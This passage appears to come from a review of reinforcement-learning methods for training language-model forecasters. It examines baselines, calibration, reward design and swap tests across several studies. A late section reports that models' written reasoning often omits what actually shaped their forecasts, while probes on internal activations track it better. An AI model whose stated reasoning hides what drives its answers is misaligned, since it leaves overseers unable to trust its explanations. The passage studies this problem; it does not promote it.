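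BLF alone achieved 57 percent of AlphaBet's improvement in Brier loss on Forecast-Dojo and 24 percent on FutureX. Better instructions can therefore produce much of the gain that training produced on Forecast-Dojo. Nobody has reported a run that combines the two, so it is unclear whether their gains would add up.

Forecasting each event on several dates accounts for 0.042 of the 0.105 improvement on Forecast-Dojo. The benefit over single-date training was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the market closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The comparison is well controlled because both versions trained on the same 1,028 events with the same number of rollouts per step, so each outcome was used about equally often over any given number of steps. The single-date version always trained on an event with the archive from one date, while the other version used archives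 from several dates. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of more varied evidence from the benefit of making outcomes harder to memorize.

Ye and colleagues tested whether AlphaBet had learned to search better or to forecast better from what it found. They saved the articles each model had retrieved and gave these fixed sets to four models, which had to forecast without tools. The table gives the Brier losses.

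| Model that forecasts | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

All four models did better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Since Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra had no part in the training, the articles must be more useful in general, not just to AlphaBet. Given the same articles, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the improvement in this test came from better forecasting and one fifth from better searching.

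Some of the improvement from training is unrelated to evidence. Without any articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 from assigning equal probabilities, and training improved its score by 0.035. The model had apparently learned to be less confident when it had little information.

The swap test accounts for only 0.074 of the full improvement of 0.105. Most of the rest comes from the untrained model, whose loss was 0.731 when it searched and forecast in one session but 0.702 when it only had to read the articles it had found. AlphaBet's loss was almost the same either way. Training may have taught AlphaBet to handle a long session of tool use, or just to finish with a readable answer. An unreadable answer counts as a loss of 2, so the difference would be explained if the untrained model gave unreadable answers on about 2 percent of forecasts.

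Other systems leave the search to a separate program. Ye and colleagues trained their starting model with a version of the OpenForecaster method, which supplies fixed articles during training. When the trained model later had to search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier loss on Forecast-Dojo was worse than before training (0.765).

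In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison of the forecasting company Mantic also treat gathering evidence and forecasting from it as separate tasks. They observe that the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments has been to combine an off-the-shelf language model with specialized context-gathering, and ask whether a model trained for forecasting would do better than the off-the-shelf one. If replacing only the model improved the results, the improvement would come from better forecasting from the same evidence, which was also the larger part of AlphaBet's improvement in the swap test.

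retrain's *Tinker Forecasting Note*, which draws lessons from the Mantic post for another training program, picks out three engineering points:

- The Brier reward is bounded, which limits the variance of the updates.
- Small groups can work because ties are rare. In mathematics, a group in which every answer is right teaches the model nothing, but two rollouts on a forecasting question usually state different probabilities and so earn different rewards.
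- The program that samples responses and the one that trains on them should agree about the probability of each token. If they disagree, the updates treat the responses as more or less likely than they were.

None of these points isolates the effect of the scoring rule. Both companies also benefit from a good result, because Mantic's business is forecasting and Thinking Machines provides Tinker, the training service Mantic used.

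### How good was the starting point?

Turtel and colleagues generated the questions for *Future-as-Label* automatically from news published before a cutoff date, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, resolved them. They trained with four rollouts per question and 32 questions per step, so 160 steps covered the training questions exactly once. They tested the trained model on 500 more generated questions and 293 human-written questions from Metaculus. The ensemble in the table takes the median of seven forecasts.

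| Model | Metaculus Brier | ECE | Generated questions Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, ensemble | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat a model seven times its size on both sets. The gain on Metaculus is especially encouraging because the training questions came from a different source.

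But the untrained model was a very weak starting point. Its log scores on the two sets (−0.721 and −0.717) were worse than the −0.693 from answering 50 percent to every question, which gives a Brier loss of 0.25. Much of its loss came from poor calibration, which is fairly easy to correct. Shifting all the forecasts in a bin equally, so that their average matches the observed frequency, lowers the bin's Brier loss by the square of the shift. Over all bins, the reduction is at least the square of the ECE. For the untrained 32-billion-parameter model on Metaculus, the squared ECE is 0.047, more than two thirds of the reduction from training. The same correction would bring the larger model's Brier loss to 0.175 or lower on Metaculus and 0.197 or lower on the generated questions, slightly better than the trained model's uncorrected scores.

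A correction fitted to the test answers looks better than one a forecaster could have made in advance, and it would also improve the trained model's forecasts, though by less. Still, Turtel and colleagues compared training against prompting and ensembles but not against recalibration, so their published comparison doesn't show how much the model learned beyond lowering its confidence.

The comparison also lacks a constant forecast at the base rate. Turtel and colleagues do not give the share of yes answers among the generated questions, but if it was 27 percent, as in their later training set, a constant forecast would have a loss of 0.197, as good as the trained model's 0.198. They do not compare the model with the Metaculus crowd either. All four researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the platform that generated the questions, so an independent test on other questions would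 be valuable. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a 400-question test in which BLF outperformed several public systems, including Foresight-32B, which appears from its name and size to be a model of this kind.

It is also unclear how much the starting model already knew. The training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, which Turtel and colleagues place after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Qwen3 was released only in spring 2025. Thinking Machines warns of the same problem in its newer recipe for Qwen3.8, whose publisher hasn't confirmed the reported cutoff. The recipe trains only on events whose markets all closed before a chosen date and validates only on events first seen on or after that date. It drops events that were open across the date, and it keeps all markets on the same event together to prevent a model from training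 on one market about an election and being tested on another.

The baseline matters even more in Levy's results. Training raised the average log score against Polymarket prices for every size of model:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untrained | −0.62 | |

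A forecast of 50 percent scores −0.693 against any price. All three small models scored below that before training, and Claude scored barely above it, so beating Claude was a modest achievement here. Forecasting the same low probability every time might also have beaten Claude. If the average price was 15 percent, for example, a constant forecast of 15 percent would have scored −0.42, the same as the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

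The best possible score is below zero, because even a forecast that exactly matches a market price of 10 percent scores −0.325. Without the average score for a perfect copy of the prices, readers can't tell how far the trained models were from the market.

Extreme answers strongly affect these averages. Levy set a minimum score of −5 per question, and avoiding that score on just over a quarter of the questions would account for the smallest model's entire improvement. The validation set had only 128 questions, so seven more or fewer scores of −5 would change the average by 0.27, about the same as the standard deviation between the two runs with the largest model (0.275).

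Some of these errors came from mistakes in the evidence supplied to the model. In one case, a search system's summary contained the false claim that a market on the Israel–Iran ceasefire had already resolved to yes. The trained model gave a probability of 100 percent, while the market price was below 1 percent.

Models of all three sizes ended at about the same level, which Levy takes as a sign that the short summaries limited them. This is plausible, because Claude gained much more from longer summaries than the small models did. In a note added in October 2026, Levy checked whether the summaries had revealed the market prices. Eight of 1,024 contained the price or a figure close to it. Four of those were in the main experiment, where they could have changed the gap between two models by at most 0.039, too little to explain the lead over Claude. The thesis has no successful run trained on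 outcomes for comparison, because the models trained that way settled on 50 percent.

### When outcomes failed on the football field

Singh and colleagues report a clearer failure of outcome rewards. Their model had to state the probability that the team with the ball would win, and the obvious reward was the Brier score against the final result. Training on this reward made the model's calibration worse. They give two reasons:

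- The result is a single draw from the probability that the model is trying to estimate, so each update pulls the forecast toward whatever happened.
- When the model reasoned before answering, rewarding the final probability turned the reasoning into incoherent arguments.

The noise problem is particularly severe in football. A game has more than a hundred plays but only one result, so all the labels from that game share the same noise.

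The replacement reward compares the forecast with how often teams in a similar situation won in past games. If that share is 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent earns 0.01 more Brier reward than one of 60 percent every time, not just on average over wins and losses. The reward still depends on past results, although Singh and colleagues call it label-free. The program averages those results before training instead of leaving the policy gradient to do so. The reward is somewhat imprecise, since a win rate from 100 independent games has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points at a true rate of 70 percent.

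To protect the reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model answer directly or let it reason but applied the updates only to the tokens of the final probability. Masking the reasoning preserved arguments that led to the stated forecast.

When it answered directly, the trained model became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a much stronger general-purpose model with no special training. The two models had the same Brier score, so the general-purpose model must have had better discrimination to offset its worse calibration. A simple table of win rates also reached this score, so the trained model was no more accurate than the table it had in effect learned.

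The market still had a slightly better Brier score. Singh and colleagues attribute this to live information, such as news of an injury, that none of the other forecasters had. Three very different forecasters reached the same score, which supports this explanation.

AlphaBet and *Future-as-Label* both improved with a proper score of single outcomes, so this failure doesn't show that such a reward can't work. Noise alone doesn't change the best report, and the worse calibration could have other causes, including repeated outcomes and division by the group's standard deviation. Replacing the outcome with a past win rate would fix those problems too, because a past win rate, like a price label, doesn't depend on how the current game ends. We therefore can't tell from the new reward's success which problem it solved.

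The remedy also requires many similar cases. Thousands of past plays resemble a given one, but a question such as whether a government will suspend a particular tariff by March has no comparable record. The nearest substitute for such questions is a market price or a broad base rate, with the biases described earlier.

### What the model knows before it answers

Excluding the reasoning from the training updates would lose little if the reasoning hardly affected the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues found signs that it has little effect in Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models trained from Qwen3 by reinforcement learning. When they made the 32-billion-parameter version answer before it had written any reasoning, its answer and confidence were mostly the same as they would have been after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy only slightly.

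The written arguments also did not reliably show what had influenced the forecast. When Sarfati and colleagues removed an article that strongly affected the answer of the 8-billion-parameter version, the reasoning stayed the same in 23 percent of cases. The change in the forecast had a correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning, compared with 0.57 for the change in the output of their probes, the small classifiers on the model's activations. The reasoning left out the influence of invented evidence less often, in only 2.9 percent of cases.

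The probes were also better calibrated for two models without forecasting training, one of which was GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet's starting point. For these models, the probes were trained on 11,835 responses marked right or wrong, and their input stopped where the final answer began.

Part of the advantage may be ordinary recalibration, because the probes were trained on correct labels and the stated confidence was not adjusted to them. A fairer test would use the same responses to fit a correction to the stated confidence. The experiments with removed articles are better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the text. The researchers are from Eternis, which made the forecaster, and Goodfire, a company that interprets the internals of AI models.

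If the forecast is largely fixed before the reasoning begins, a policy gradient that rewards every token gives most of its credit to text that did little to produce the score. This would add noise to training, and it is consistent with the incoherent arguments in the football experiment. The problem applies less to an agent such as AlphaBet, whose early text determines which articles it reads.
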